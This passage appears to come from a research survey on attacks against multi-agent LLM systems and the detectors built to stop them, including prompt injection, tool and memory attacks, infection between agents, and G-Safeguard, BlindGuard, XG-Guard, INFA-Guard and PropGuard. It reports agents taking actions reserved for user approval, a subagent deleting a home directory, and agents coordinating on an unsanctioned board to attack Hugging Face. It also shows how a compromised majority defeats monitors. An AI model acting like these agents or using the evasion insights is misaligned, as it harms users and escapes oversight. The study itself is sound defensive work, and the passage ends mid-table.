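Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MasDrift*, show how a group can lose context without any attacker. They wrote 600 office tasks in which the user asks for some preparation but reserves certain actions for later approval. One task asks for a draft of a referral letter, and the agents also have a tool that could fax it. Averaged over five models, a single agent took a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks, and networks of equals did so in 0.7%. Hierarchies, where supervisors restate the task for workers, did so in 11.7%. The rate in hierarchies rose from 2.7% with one level of supervision to 19.8% with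 three. When a restriction was lost, it was usually lost at the first handoff, so a worker that then faxes the letter may be doing what its instructions seem to require.

Mixed teams did worse still. In hierarchies of only GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong model, agents took reserved actions in 1.0% of tasks. In hierarchies of only the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano, the average was about 9%. When Sol led and Nano did the work, it was 24.9%. Sol often dropped the restriction when it restated the task, but Sol workers usually avoided the reserved actions anyway, while Nano workers did not. This is probably the best evidence that the problem is distinct, because even testing each model in a team of its own kind would not have predicted the result.

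Splitting up a task can also hide a malicious user's purpose. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on harmful browser tasks. A single agent completed 10% of them, while a coordinator with four specialists completed 31%, because each specialist received only a small step such as a click. Other designs were safer than the single agent, such as a coordinator with one general-purpose worker, which completed 3% to 5%.

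One solution is to give the filter the missing context. In the browser tests, an ordinary filter could judge the whole harmful request as it enters the system. For the office tasks, Xu and colleagues added a separate checker that reads the user's original request, lists what each tool may do, and compares every tool call with that list. It reduced unauthorised actions in all six model configurations and changed task completion by at most 4.5 percentage points. Passing the list from agent to agent instead lowered task completion by up to 36.3 points, because agents narrowed the permissions too far at each handoff. The separate checker did not use the agents' messages to one another. A filter that sees only text is therefore not enough, but the context it needs may come from the user and the developer alone.

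### The case for many single-model problems

Put together, these replies make a serious case that a group needs no special defence. The argument works round by round and rests on two assumptions:

- A filter on every channel lets through only sound messages.
- An agent that nobody has tampered with, and that has read only sound messages, writes sound messages.

In round 1, the filter removes agent 4's argument, so the other five read only sound messages and stay sound. The same holds in every later round, so no infection occurs, whatever the shape of the graph, and the defender can ignore the graph. Some formal work already treats single agents and groups alike. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) defines privilege escalation in both as an action outside the minimum set that the user's request requires.

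There is evidence for each part of this programme. The wide range of results in *MASTER* suggests that a better-trained model can remove much of the risk. The malware tests give mixed results for tight permissions. Lupinacci and colleagues gave three models a tool meant only for testing a network connection. When the malicious request came from another agent, the receiving agent acted only on the harmless part. When it came from a user or a document, all three models still ran the malware, because they passed the tool an address with the malicious command attached. With a file-search tool that can also run commands, the attack worked between agents too, so permissions have to limit what a tool can actually do, whatever its stated purpose. *MasDrift* describes a real case from July 2026, in which a user asked a coding agent to clean up one project folder and a subagent deleted most of the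 user's home directory. Restricting the subagent to the project folder would have prevented this, whichever agent made the mistake.

The best evidence for filters on channels comes from Huang and colleagues, who added an "inspector" to a coding team, an extra agent that reads every message and corrects errors. Faulty profiles had cut the team's score from 76.2 to 43.3, and the inspector raised it to 74.4. Errors inserted into messages had cut the score to 40.9, and the inspector raised it to 67.7. When the researchers also told every agent to challenge the others' work, the scores reached 75.0 and 73.8.

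The two assumptions are still hard to meet. Suppose the filter misses one bad message in ten. Agent 4 sends two messages per round, so over three rounds it has six chances to get one through. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. If the filter always classifies the same argument the same way, the chance stays at 10%, but an argument that gets through once will get through every time.

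The second assumption fails even without an attack, since agent 6 started with the wrong answer on its own. An inspector that knew enough to reject "Mercury" would be something like a seventh agent, and a persuasive paragraph might mislead it too. Permissions don't help here, because agent 5 needs no dangerous tool to give a wrong answer. Single-model defences therefore look more promising against forbidden actions, which a checker can compare with a list, than against false beliefs.

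### What evidence would decide the question

Much of the disagreement comes down to what information a check needs. A direct test would compare three versions of the same detector on the same systems, at the same false positive rate:

1. The first version sees only the text of each message.
2. The second also sees the sender's role, its permissions and the user's original request.
3. The third also sees the other agents' messages and the communication graph.

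If the third version finds no more attacked and infected modules than the second, and prevents no more damage, the sceptics are right about those systems. The attacks would have to include quiet persuasion as well as obvious commands, because a text filter can catch obvious commands without context.

Researchers could also test whether results from single models predict results from teams. They would measure how often each model fails when it works alone behind a filter with tight permissions, use those rates to forecast the team's failures, and compare the forecast with what happens when the team runs. If the models' individual failures explain the team's failures, the forecast should be close, including for mixed teams like the one led by Sol. The share of wrong agents should also stay flat from round to round.

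In the astronomy example, the third version of the detector could detect that agent 5 changed its answer just after reading agent 4's message, while agents 1, 2 and 3 still answered Jupiter. This helps only if the second version, which has the question and agent 4's role, would have failed to flag agent 4's first message.

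## What counts as an anomalous module

If a detector flags agent 5 in the astronomy example, it has found a module that gives a wrong answer, but not the one that somebody tampered with. Some papers would count that flag as a success and others as a false alarm, although all of them write about "malicious", "compromised" or "anomalous" agents. The papers often label different things, and when they do, their results aren't comparable.

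### An agent, a part of an agent or a single step

Most detectors for multi-agent systems label whole agents. Wang and colleagues, for example, label each agent at the end of every round. The detector in *When Agents Go Rogue* classifies an agent each time it writes a response, so an agent's label can change from sound to compromised between responses. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) labels single actions. An action is anomalous if it fails a check against the known answer, and no attacker is involved.

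The unit can also depend on when the check takes place. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) has separate tests for before, during and after a run. Before the run, a detector has to identify the capabilities, such as tools, that an agent's declared role or task does not need. During the run, it has to predict whether the whole run will fail. Afterwards, it has to determine whether the run failed or, in another test, which step went wrong.

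These choices greatly change how much gets labeled anomalous. In the discussion that ended with all six agents answering Mercury, the agents gave 24 answers, including those they gave before they started talking. A label for tampering applies to one of the six agents, while a label for wrong answers applies to 14 of the 24 answers, only four of which came from agent 4.

It is risky to classify an agent as anomalous because one of its steps is. Suppose a sound agent has an independent 5% chance of getting each step wrong. Over 20 steps, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An operator who isolated every agent that made an error would lose most of the sound agents on tasks of 20 steps or more.

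A whole agent is also a coarse unit for repairs. An operator who knows only that agent 4 is anomalous can cut its channels, but can't tell whether to restore its instructions, clean its memory or remove a tool.

### Four conditions that are easy to confuse

A module can stand out for at least four reasons, whatever the unit. The last row of the table assumes that agent 1 resisted in the final round instead of switching to Mercury.

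| Condition | Example | Cause | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | Agent 4 argues for Mercury | An attacker rewrote its instructions | Isolate or restore it |
| Infected | Agent 5 switches from Jupiter to Mercury | It believed agent 4 | Correct its answer and keep it |
| Honestly mistaken | Agent 6 first answers Mars | Its model got the question wrong | Let the other agents correct it |
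| Unusual but correct | Agent 1 answers Jupiter when the other five answer Mercury | Nothing went wrong | Leave it alone |

A detector given only one message often can't distinguish these cases. Agents 4 and 5 might send the same paragraph about Mercury, and agents 4 and 6 both start with a wrong answer that differs only in its cause. Some detection mistakes are also more harmful than others. Isolating the lone dissenter removes the last agent with the right answer, whereas agent 6, if isolated in the first round, was about to correct itself.

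A specialist is another module that is unusual but correct. If five agents in a software team exchange code and a sixth checks the licences of borrowed code, the sixth agent's messages will differ from the others' in every sound run because they are about copyright law. Even agents with the same job can differ enough for a detector to flag them wrongly. Miao and colleagues describe a probability question on which their detector flagged sound agents because the agents laid out the calculation in an unusual format or added assumptions.

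The conditions also don't always match good and bad behaviour. An attacked module may still behave well if its model ignores the instruction the attacker planted. Such a module would be anomalous under a label that records tampering, but not under one based on its answers.

Wang and colleagues also do not clearly separate attacked agents from infected ones. Their set of attacked agents starts with the ones the attacker altered and grows from round to round as those agents corrupt others. By the last round, it can therefore include agents like agent 5. The set never shrinks, so the notation cannot represent an agent that recovers.

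### Infected modules as a separate target

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *INFA-GUARD*, published in January, make infection a category of its own. Their definition uses a function J, which is 1 if the attack has failed to affect a reply and 0 if it has succeeded. An agent is infected in round k if it meets three conditions:

- The attacker did not alter it directly.
- J was 1 for its initial reply.
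- J is 0 for its reply in round k.

Agent 5 fits this definition from round 1 onwards. Agent 6 is harder to classify because it began with Mars, switched to Jupiter and ended with Mercury. If J checks whether a reply contains the attacker's answer, agent 6 started at 1 and became infected in round 2. If J checks whether the answer is correct, agent 6 started at 0 and can never count as infected, even while it argues for Mercury. The second reading matches Zhou and colleagues' attack success rate, which is the share of agents whose behaviour is malicious or incorrect.

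The definition also doesn't specify a cause. If agent 1 had believed agent 6's honest mistake and switched to Mars, it would count as infected on the second reading, although no attacker was involved. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless offer a proof that every infected agent has an attacked or infected neighbour. They assume that a sound agent goes wrong only when such a neighbour influences it, which is a reasonable working rule but doesn't follow from the definition.

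To find out whether infected modules matter, the researchers compared three set-ups: no defence, a defence that treated only attacked modules, and one that treated infected modules too. After three rounds, the attack success rate was 11% higher for memory attacks and 30% higher for tool attacks under the defence that treated only attacked modules than under the one that treated both kinds. The researchers also report that the success rate rose between rounds 1 and 3 by 7% for memory attacks and 5% for tool attacks, apparently with infected modules left untreated.

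Zhou and colleagues do not state whether the 30% difference is relative or in percentage points. If the full defence left a rate of 5%, a rate 30 percentage points higher would be 35%, while a rate 30% higher in relative terms would be only 6.5%. Percentage points are much more likely, because the paper elsewhere gives "12.9%" as its largest lead over a rival defence, and that is exactly the gap between two rates in its main results, 26.3% and 13.4%.

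### How INFA-Guard works

The defence runs after each round of discussion:

1. It turns each agent's messages into numerical summaries and combines the latest one, the change since the previous round and the average so far. A sudden change can be a sign of infection.
2. A graph neural network, which updates each agent's summary using those of its neighbours, gives every agent two probabilities, one of being attacked and one of being infected. Different parts of the network handle early and late rounds.
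3. It checks whether the labels make sense together. If an agent looks infected but no neighbour looks suspicious, the defence drops the label when the agent is more than two steps from any suspected attacker and its probability of infection is not clearly rising. Otherwise, it flags the most suspicious neighbour as well.
4. It replaces each attacked agent with a copy of the agent that is least likely to be an attacker. It keeps each infected agent, but a language model rewrites that agent's reply.

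Training pushes the network towards the same neighbour rule. For each agent, the training penalty includes the term p(1 − a)²(1 − b)², where p is the agent's probability of infection, a is the highest probability of attack among its neighbours, and b is the highest probability of infection among them. For an agent with p = 0.8, the term is about 0.005 if a is 0.9 and b is 0.2, but about 0.52 if a and b are both 0.1. The network therefore learns to avoid calling an agent infected when no neighbour could have infected it.

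Zhou and colleagues tested the defence on randomly connected groups of agents. The table gives the percentage of agents that behaved maliciously or incorrectly after three rounds.

| Test | GPT-4o-mini, no defence | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard | Qwen3-235B, no defence | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, common-sense questions | 59.3 | 31.7 | 23.3 | 79.3 | 26.3 | 13.4 |
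| Prompt injection, general knowledge | 41.0 | 17.5 | 15.0 | 58.3 | 22.7 | 20.0 |
| Prompt injection, mathematics | 18.0 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 11.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Tool attack | 67.5 | 13.1 | 2.1 | 14.3 | 7.3 | 3.7 |
| Memory attack | 38.3 | 18.0 | 6.1 | 44.0 | 13.3 | 8.7 |

On average, the rate fell from about 43% to 10%, the 33-point reduction the paper reports. INFA-Guard's average lead over the best rival in each test was 4.5 points. AgentSafe, a defence that controls agents' access to data, did better on tool attacks against Qwen, where it cut the rate to 0.3%. INFA-Guard also worked in larger groups without retraining, cutting the rate from 20.9% to 9.1% with 20 agents and from 17.3% to 9.2% with 50.

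The gains on memory and tool attacks look real, but they may not come entirely from recognising infection. GPT-4o rewrites infected agents' replies and is instructed to give the correct answer. In the GPT-4o-mini tests, a stronger model was therefore answering some of the questions, which would help with ordinary mistakes as well as infections. G-Safeguard has no rewriting step, so a fairer comparison would give both defences the same one. This objection applies less to tool attacks, where the problem is obeying a harmful command rather than not knowing an answer.

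The measure counts every wrong answer, so much of the error left in the mathematics results may be ordinary mistakes that no attack detector should be expected to remove. With GPT-4o-mini, the measure stayed at 6.7% in all three rounds under both defences, and it was also 6.7% after round 1 without a defence. The majority was wrong on 6.7% of questions too, as would happen if all the agents failed the same few problems.

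The sample is also small. Most whole-team results are multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests about 60 questions per test. On general knowledge with GPT-4o-mini, the majority was right 85.0% of the time under INFA-Guard and 81.7% under G-Safeguard, a difference of about two questions.

Replacing an attacked agent with a copy of another agent suits teams whose members all answer the same question, because the copy has the other agent's role, memory and tools as well as its model. In an office team, replacing an attacked database agent with a copy of the email writer would stop the attack but leave no agent to query the database.

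### What a detector compares a module with

A module is anomalous relative to some baseline, and detectors use different baselines. One is past sound behaviour. The detector in *When Agents Go Rogue* averages agents' internal states over runs known to be sound, then gives an agent a higher score the further it is from that average. This method can catch a module even when the whole group has gone wrong, but it can raise false alarms when normal behaviour changes.

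When agents work in rounds, the detector can update the average by keeping 70% of the old value and taking 30% from the agents it passed as normal in the previous round. After three updates, the original sound runs make up 34% (0.7³) of the average. The slow update limits the effect of one missed infection, but if the detector keeps missing infected modules, they gradually become part of what it treats as normal.

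Another option is to compare each module with the others at the same moment. In *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) average all the agents' current messages into a "theme" and score each agent by its distance from that theme, both for whole sentences and for individual words or parts of words. They chose this because normal behaviour changes with the topic, so a fixed reference may fit badly. However, compromised agents also contribute to the average they are judged against.

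A developer could instead start from the assigned role, as in the test of declared capabilities in *CatchBench*. A tool that sends faxes is normal for an agent that handles correspondence and excessive for one that only proofreads. But it is difficult to decide what a role needs. For one group of coding agents, Zhao and colleagues counted a capability as excessive if the agent had not used it in one recorded run, and they acknowledge that this doesn't prove the agent would never need it. In another of their six data sources, the needed capability always came first in the list, so a rule based only on position found all 510 excess capabilities without error and without any information about roles.

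Roles also give no protection if the attacker writes them. In *Who's the Mole?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) consider a company that sells a multi-agent system and gives one agent a role designed to use too many tokens, the units of text that models process. That agent does exactly what its role requires. Xie and colleagues also assume that malicious agents can join the discussion naturally without openly showing bad intent.

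The most demanding standard compares a module's answer with the correct one. Researchers can use it in tests because they know the correct answers, and it exposes an error even when all six agents agree on the wrong answer. Operators can rarely use it in practice because they usually don't know the answers to the questions they ask. It also misses an attacked module that answers correctly while leaking data.

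The next table shows whether a detector would flag each module from the astronomy example under each standard.

| Module | Past sound behaviour | Other modules now | Assigned role | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked (agent 4) | Yes, if its messages or internal state change enough | Yes, while few agents agree with it | Only if it exceeds its role | Yes |
| Infected (agent 5) | Depends on what the detector measures | Yes, while few agents agree with it | No | Yes |
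| Honestly mistaken (agent 6, before discussion) | No, if similar mistakes were common before | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lone correct dissenter (agent 1) | No | Yes | No | No |

An operator who wants to catch only attacks and their effects needs a column that reads yes, yes, no, no, and none of the four reliably does. Comparison with the correct answer also flags agent 6's honest mistake, because its answer, Mars, is wrong. Telling an infected module from an honestly mistaken one requires a record of the module's answer before it read its neighbours' messages, which is why the change between rounds is a useful input for INFA-Guard.

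### When the group sets the standard

Comparing modules with one another can make the sound ones look anomalous, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a system has six modules, and each module's anomaly score is the negative of its average similarity to all six, including itself. A score closer to zero is more anomalous. *BlindGuard* uses a score of this form. Suppose also that two modules have a similarity of 1 if they give the same answer and 0.2 if they don't.

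With five sound modules and one attacked module, each sound module scores −(5 × 1 + 1 × 0.2)/6, or about −0.87. The attacked module scores −(1 × 1 + 5 × 0.2)/6, or about −0.33, so it clearly stands out. The result changes as more modules switch to the attacker's answer.

| Sound modules | Compromised modules | Score of each sound module | Score of each compromised module | Which modules stand out |
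|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | −0.87 | −0.33 | Compromised |
| 4 | 2 | −0.73 | −0.47 | Compromised |
| 3 | 3 | −0.60 | −0.60 | Neither |
| 2 | 4 | −0.47 | −0.73 | Sound |

The discussion about the planets matches two of these rows at different points. After round 1, agents 4 and 5 answer Mercury, and the detector ranks them as most anomalous. After round 2, only agents 1 and 2 still answer Jupiter, and the detector would flag them. An operator who isolated the flagged agents would then remove the only two correct ones. After round 3, all six agents agree on Mercury, every score is −1, and no agent stands out.

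If a camp contains k of n modules and the similarity across camps is s, each member scores −(s + (1 − s)k/n), so members of the larger camp look more normal for any s below 1. With two camps, the detector therefore fails once half the modules are compromised. Byzantine agreement with unsigned messages fails sooner, at one third, because its members have to rely on one another's reports, while this detector reads every message directly.

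The compromised majority also benefits from giving the same wrong answer, which the infection spreads. If the four compromised modules each gave a different wrong answer, each would score −0.33 and the two sound ones −0.47, so the detector would again flag the compromised modules. The score also can't show why a module deviates. Before the discussion, four agents answer Jupiter, agent 4 answers Mercury and agent 6 answers Mars. Agents 4 and 6 both score −0.33, so the score can't distinguish the attacked module from the one that made an honest mistake.

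Real messages don't divide neatly into two camps with fixed similarities, but a compromised majority is realistic. In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

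Whether joining was anomalous depends on the comparison group:

| Comparison group | Share that joined the attack | Who is in the minority |
|---|---|---|
| All agents launched, at least 20,000 | At most about 3.5% | Agents that joined |
| About 1,200 agents on the message board | About 58% | Agents that stayed out |
| 533 agents active on the board for at least four hours before the attack | Over 90% | Agents that stayed out |

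A detector that compared each agent with all the launched agents could have treated the attackers as rare exceptions. A detector that compared each agent with its messaging partners would have treated joining the attack as normal. Among the 533 agents that METR examined most closely on this point, the second detector would have flagged the few dozen that did not take part.

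## Detecting a module by its messages and its connections

Many researchers judge a module in relation to the agents it exchanges messages with. Wang and colleagues built G-Safeguard on this idea, arguing that agents influence one another too much for a detector to ignore an agent's neighbours.

Connections alone are a poor way to detect an anomalous module. The table shows the share of each agent's two neighbours that disagree with it in the astronomy example.

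| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 | Agent 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 50% | 0% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| After round 1 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Before the discussion, agent 5 disagrees with both of its neighbours even though its answer is right. After round 1, the attacked agent 4 and the sound agent 3 each agree with one neighbour and disagree with the other, so agreement alone can't distinguish them. A detector also needs the content of the agents' messages.

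### How G-Safeguard works

G-Safeguard runs after every round of discussion:

1. A small language model turns each agent's messages, past and present, into a vector. A vector is a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
2. The detector also makes a vector for each channel from the messages that have passed along it.
3. A graph neural network mixes each agent's vector with the vectors of the agents that write to it.
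4. A final function turns the mixed vector into a probability that the agent is under attack.
5. If G-Safeguard judges an agent to be under attack, it cuts that agent's outgoing channels for the next round.

In symbols, one layer of the network replaces agent i's vector hᵢ with a new one:

hᵢ (new) = COMB(hᵢ, AGGR{ψ(hⱼ, eᵢⱼ)})

Here j runs over the agents that send messages to agent i, and eᵢⱼ is the vector of the channel between agents i and j. The function ψ combines each neighbour's vector with the channel's vector, AGGR pools the results from all the neighbours, and COMB merges the pooled result with agent i's own vector. One layer covers only direct neighbours. With two layers, agent 6's vector would also reflect agent 4, which influences agent 6 through agent 5.

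The probability of attack is then pᵢ = σ(f(hᵢ)). The function f reduces the vector to a single number, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) maps that number to a value between 0 and 1. For example, 2 becomes a probability of 0.88, and −2 becomes 0.12.

The network learns these functions from labelled conversations. For the prompt injections, Wang and colleagues combined questions with random graphs containing 20% to 100% of the possible channels, and sampled 800 of these combinations. All training conversations came from agents running on GPT-4o-mini. Because the network applies the same functions to every agent, it can handle a group of any size or shape without retraining.

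### What G-Safeguard achieved

Wang and colleagues presented the detector in July 2025 at ACL, a leading conference on language technology. In the published abstract, as in the February preprint, they claim that it recovers over 40% of performance under prompt injection. The preprint's detailed results, used below, suggest that this figure describes the best cases. On common-sense questions, the share of misbehaving agents fell by an average of about 18 percentage points in chains and trees, and about 25 points in stars and random graphs.

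The next table gives that share for chains after three rounds.

| Underlying model | Prompt injection, no defence | Prompt injection, G-Safeguard | Tool attack, no defence | Tool attack, G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 46% | 28% | 37% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 23% | 16% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52% | 35% | 70% | 61% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 50% | 29% | 21% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55% | 31% | 43% | 43% |

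For prompt injection with GPT-4o-mini, the exact figures are 45.93% without the defence and 27.50% with it. The undefended agents started at 29.06% and the defended agents at 26.88%, so G-Safeguard stopped nearly all of the spread but did not reduce the initial errors. The defence had not yet acted at the start, so the gap of about two points between the starting figures gives a rough idea of the noise.

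The tool attacks are less encouraging. Half of the undefended Llama agents followed the hidden command in their first replies, before any channel could be cut. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, the defence made matters worse in all four shapes:

| Shape | No defence | G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 20.8% | 29.2% |
| Tree | 25.9% | 29.3% |
| Star | 16.7% | 25.0% |
| Random | 17.5% | 24.2% |

The percentages fit a sample of about 120 agents per cell, so the change in the chain amounts to about ten agents. A change that size could be chance in one cell but is less likely to be in four. The detector, which had learned from GPT-4o-mini's writing, may have caused the change by cutting off sound Haiku agents whose messages would have helped the others resist. For DeepSeek-V3 in a chain, the preprint's main table gives 42.67% with the defence and its appendix gives 50.88%, so the defence either had no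 effect or did harm.

Wang and colleagues also applied the detector, trained on groups of eight, to much larger groups. The defence made the largest difference with 65 agents, where 50.77% misbehaved after three rounds without it and 11.54% with it. In groups of 20, 35, 50 and 80, 23% to 27% misbehaved without the defence and at most 3.5% with it. Several of these groups started at 0%, which suggests that the count excludes the attacked agents.

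In teams with varied roles, the detector's accuracy at recognising attackers was above 80%. Later studies that copied the set-up used three attackers among eight agents, and in such a group a detector that never flagged anyone would already be 62.5% accurate.

All five models date from 2024 and are now old. Most tests of the later detectors described below also used GPT-4o-mini, even in papers from 2026.

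### What happens when a channel is cut

G-Safeguard cuts only the outgoing channels of a flagged agent, so the agent can still receive messages from the others and correct itself. BlindGuard cuts the channels in both directions, which also stops the flagged agent from getting any more information about the task.

The damage from removing an agent depends on the shape of the graph. Removing agent 4 from the ring leaves the other five connected in a line. If the detector also wrongly removes agent 1, the line splits into agents 2 and 3 and agents 5 and 6, and the two pairs can no longer correct each other. In a star, removing the hub disconnects all the remaining agents from one another.

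A developer could also change the graph without waiting for a clear culprit. The published version of *NetSafe* (2025) found that larger and more densely connected systems were more vulnerable to spreading attacks, which is a reason to use fewer channels from the start. It also found that a star-shaped network lost 29.7% of its task performance. *TopoSHIELD* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the graph as the risk changes. It reports 58% less toxicity with GPT-4o, while the agents still succeeded at more than 90% of their tasks.

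### BlindGuard learns without examples of attacks

Miao and colleagues trained BlindGuard only on normal conversations. BlindGuard describes each agent with three vectors: the vector of its own message, the average vector of its neighbours' messages, and the average vector of all the messages in the group. It joins the three end to end, and a small neural network compresses the result. The group average is meant to catch several attackers who are neighbours, since their messages resemble one another but differ from the rest of the group's.

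The detector still needs something abnormal to learn from, so Miao and colleagues manufacture it. They pick some sound agents and add noise to their message vectors:

x (corrupted) = x + α‖x‖ · ε/‖ε‖

Here ‖x‖ is the length of the original vector x, ε is a random vector and α sets the strength of the noise. If x has length 5 and α is 0.4, the corrupted vector is a distance 2 from x in a random direction.

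Training then pulls the sound agents' compressed vectors together and pushes the corrupted ones away. For two sound agents with similarity s, the penalty is

−log[e^(s/T) / (e^(s/T) + Σ e^(sₖ/T))]

where sₖ is the first agent's similarity to each corrupted agent and T is a constant that sets how sharply the penalty reacts. Suppose T is 0.5, the two sound agents have a similarity of 0.9, and there is one corrupted agent. If the first agent's similarity to the corrupted one is also 0.9, the penalty is 0.69. If training reduces that similarity to 0.1, the penalty falls to 0.18. Miao and colleagues preferred this method to a simple classifier because real attackers don't look like random noise, and a classifier might learn to recognise only the noise.

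When it runs, BlindGuard uses the similarity score from the earlier two-camp calculation, which can fail once half the agents are compromised. The tests began below that level, with three attackers among the eight agents.

When trained on labelled attacks, G-Safeguard clearly outperformed BlindGuard. Its AUROC ranged from 0.94 to 1.00 across the 24 combinations of attack and graph shape, while BlindGuard's ranged from 0.60 to 0.94. BlindGuard exceeded 0.80 in only 11 of the 24, although Miao and colleagues write that it is comparable in most cases, with an AUROC above 0.80. BlindGuard was weakest on mathematics problems, perhaps because a wrong solution looks much like a right one.

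The order reversed when the attack was new. The researchers trained on data from the prompt-injection test and then tested with memory attacks on common-sense questions.

| Shape | G-Safeguard, attack type in training | G-Safeguard, new attack type | BlindGuard, new attack type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Tree | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Star | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Random | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.78 |

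These AUROC values probably reflect only which three agents the detector flagged in each of 60 conversations, not a full ranking of the agents. Nearly all of them are multiples of 1/225, as expected if they were computed from those flags alone. In that case, AUROC equals 0.2 + 0.8r, where r is the share of attackers that the detector caught. With the new attack type, G-Safeguard caught about half of the attackers and BlindGuard about 70%, while random flagging would catch 37.5%.

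Both figures depend on the detector always flagging the three highest-scoring agents in tests that always have exactly three attackers. In a group with no attackers, the same rule would wrongly cut off three of the eight agents. An operator would have to replace it with a score threshold, and the results don't show how many false alarms that would cause.

### XG-Guard looks at individual words

A harmful instruction may take up only a few words of a long, otherwise ordinary message, and one vector for the whole message can blur it. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, which appeared at ACL in July 2026, describes XG-Guard, a method that addresses this problem. It scores each agent by how far its message and its individual words lie from the average, or theme, of the discussion.

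Pan and colleagues train the detector by pairing each agent with the theme of its own conversation and with the theme of another conversation chosen at random. The detector learns to score the first pairing as normal and the second as abnormal. Like BlindGuard, it needs no labelled attacks.

Graph neural networks mix each agent's vector with its neighbours' vectors, which makes the agents look more alike and can hide the one that differs. To counter this, XG-Guard also adds each agent's original vector back after the mixing step.

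Combining the two scores takes some care. The final score is

s = a + Cov(a, b) · b

where a is the score for the whole message, b is the score for its words, and Cov(a, b) is their covariance, which is negative when high values of one tend to go with low values of the other. Suppose an attacker has a = 1.5 and b = −1.2, and the covariance is −0.8. Its final score is 1.5 + 0.96 = 2.46, so a misleading word score still counts against the attacker.

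For tool attacks in a tree, the AUROC was 0.91 using whole messages only. It fell to 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, when the researchers averaged the two scores, and rose to 0.996 with the covariance correction. Pan and colleagues explain that unusual words can pull the theme towards the attackers, so the benign agents look abnormal.

The next table compares the three detectors in chains of GPT-4o-mini agents. Each cell gives the share of agents that misbehaved after three rounds, with the AUROC in brackets.

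| Test | No defence | G-Safeguard | BlindGuard | XG-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, common-sense questions | 43.0% | 19.7% (1.00) | 23.7% (0.78) | 21.7% (0.87) |
| Prompt injection, general knowledge | 34.3% | 17.0% (0.98) | 20.3% (0.84) | 18.3% (0.95) |
| Prompt injection, mathematics | 13.7% | 9.3% (0.99) | 10.7% (0.65) | 8.7% (0.98) |
| Tool attack | 45.9% | 9.2% (1.00) | 16.8% (0.85) | 9.5% (1.00) |
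| Memory attack, document questions | 20.3% | 4.0% (1.00) | 14.7% (0.81) | 3.7% (1.00) |
| Memory attack, common-sense questions | 21.3% | 5.7% (0.96) | 12.3% (0.71) | 2.7% (0.91) |

XG-Guard nearly matches G-Safeguard without using labels. Pan and colleagues state that its AUROC exceeds 0.90 in every setting, but their results include two exceptions, both for prompt injection on common-sense questions. The AUROC there is 0.87 in the chain and 0.898 in the tree. Better detection also brings diminishing returns. In the first row, the AUROC ranges from 0.78 to 1.00, but the share of misbehaving agents differs by only four points, probably because many of the remaining errors are honest mistakes.

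XG-Guard can also highlight the words that raised an agent's score, such as "should be accepted as accurate" and "find the personal details". The first phrase supports the earlier suspicion that detectors do well in these tests partly by detecting a pushy tone, which a subtler attacker might avoid. XG-Guard sometimes highlighted punctuation too, because the language model that makes the vectors stores some of the surrounding meaning in punctuation marks.

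### Tracing an attack back and replaying the discussion

As its developers admit, G-Safeguard identifies an attacker only after some other agents have gone wrong, and cutting the attacker's channels doesn't change what those agents now treat as true. In *PropGuard*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to undo the damage by finding where it started.

Their graph has a separate point for each agent in each round, so it records when something happened as well as who was involved. Earlier, Zhou, Wang and Yang (2025), in *GUARDIAN*, had also modelled the collaboration as a graph that changes over time, but GUARDIAN responds by removing suspicious agents. PropGuard proceeds differently:

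1. A graph neural network reads only the agents' replies and gives each point a risk score. The three riskiest points become starting places.
2. An inspector, which is a small language model with four billion parameters, explores outwards from each starting place. It reads the messages, memory and tool results at the nearby points, then adds another point or stops.
3. GPT-4o-mini checks each point that the inspector collected. If it finds harm, it decides whether the cause was a message, a tool, the memory or the agent itself.
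4. PropGuard treats a harmful point as a source if no earlier harmful point leads to it. It repairs the source, for example by cleaning the memory or suppressing an instruction.
5. The agents then redo every later step that depended on the source.

In the discussion that ended with six votes for Mercury, the inspector might start from agent 1's final answer and trace the error back through agent 6 in round 2 and agent 5 in round 1 to agent 4's first message. PropGuard would then restore agent 4's instructions and rerun the discussion. Agent 6's initial answer of Mars would probably count as a second source, because it is misleading and nothing harmful came before it. This misdiagnosis would do little harm, since agent 6 would only have to answer again.

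Yan and colleagues trained the inspector by reinforcement learning on simulated attacks. Its reward rises when the points it collects match the contaminated ones. Each point it adds also contributes p − γ to the reward, where p is the point's risk score and γ is a fixed penalty. This discourages it from adding low-risk points. The training requires a record of how each simulated attack spread, which is more detailed than the labels BlindGuard was designed to avoid.

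The table shows the share of GPT-4o-mini agents that misbehaved in random graphs. It includes INFA-Guard, which treats infected agents separately, and Qwen3Guard, a safety filter that does not use the graph.

| Test | No defence | Qwen3Guard | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard | PropGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
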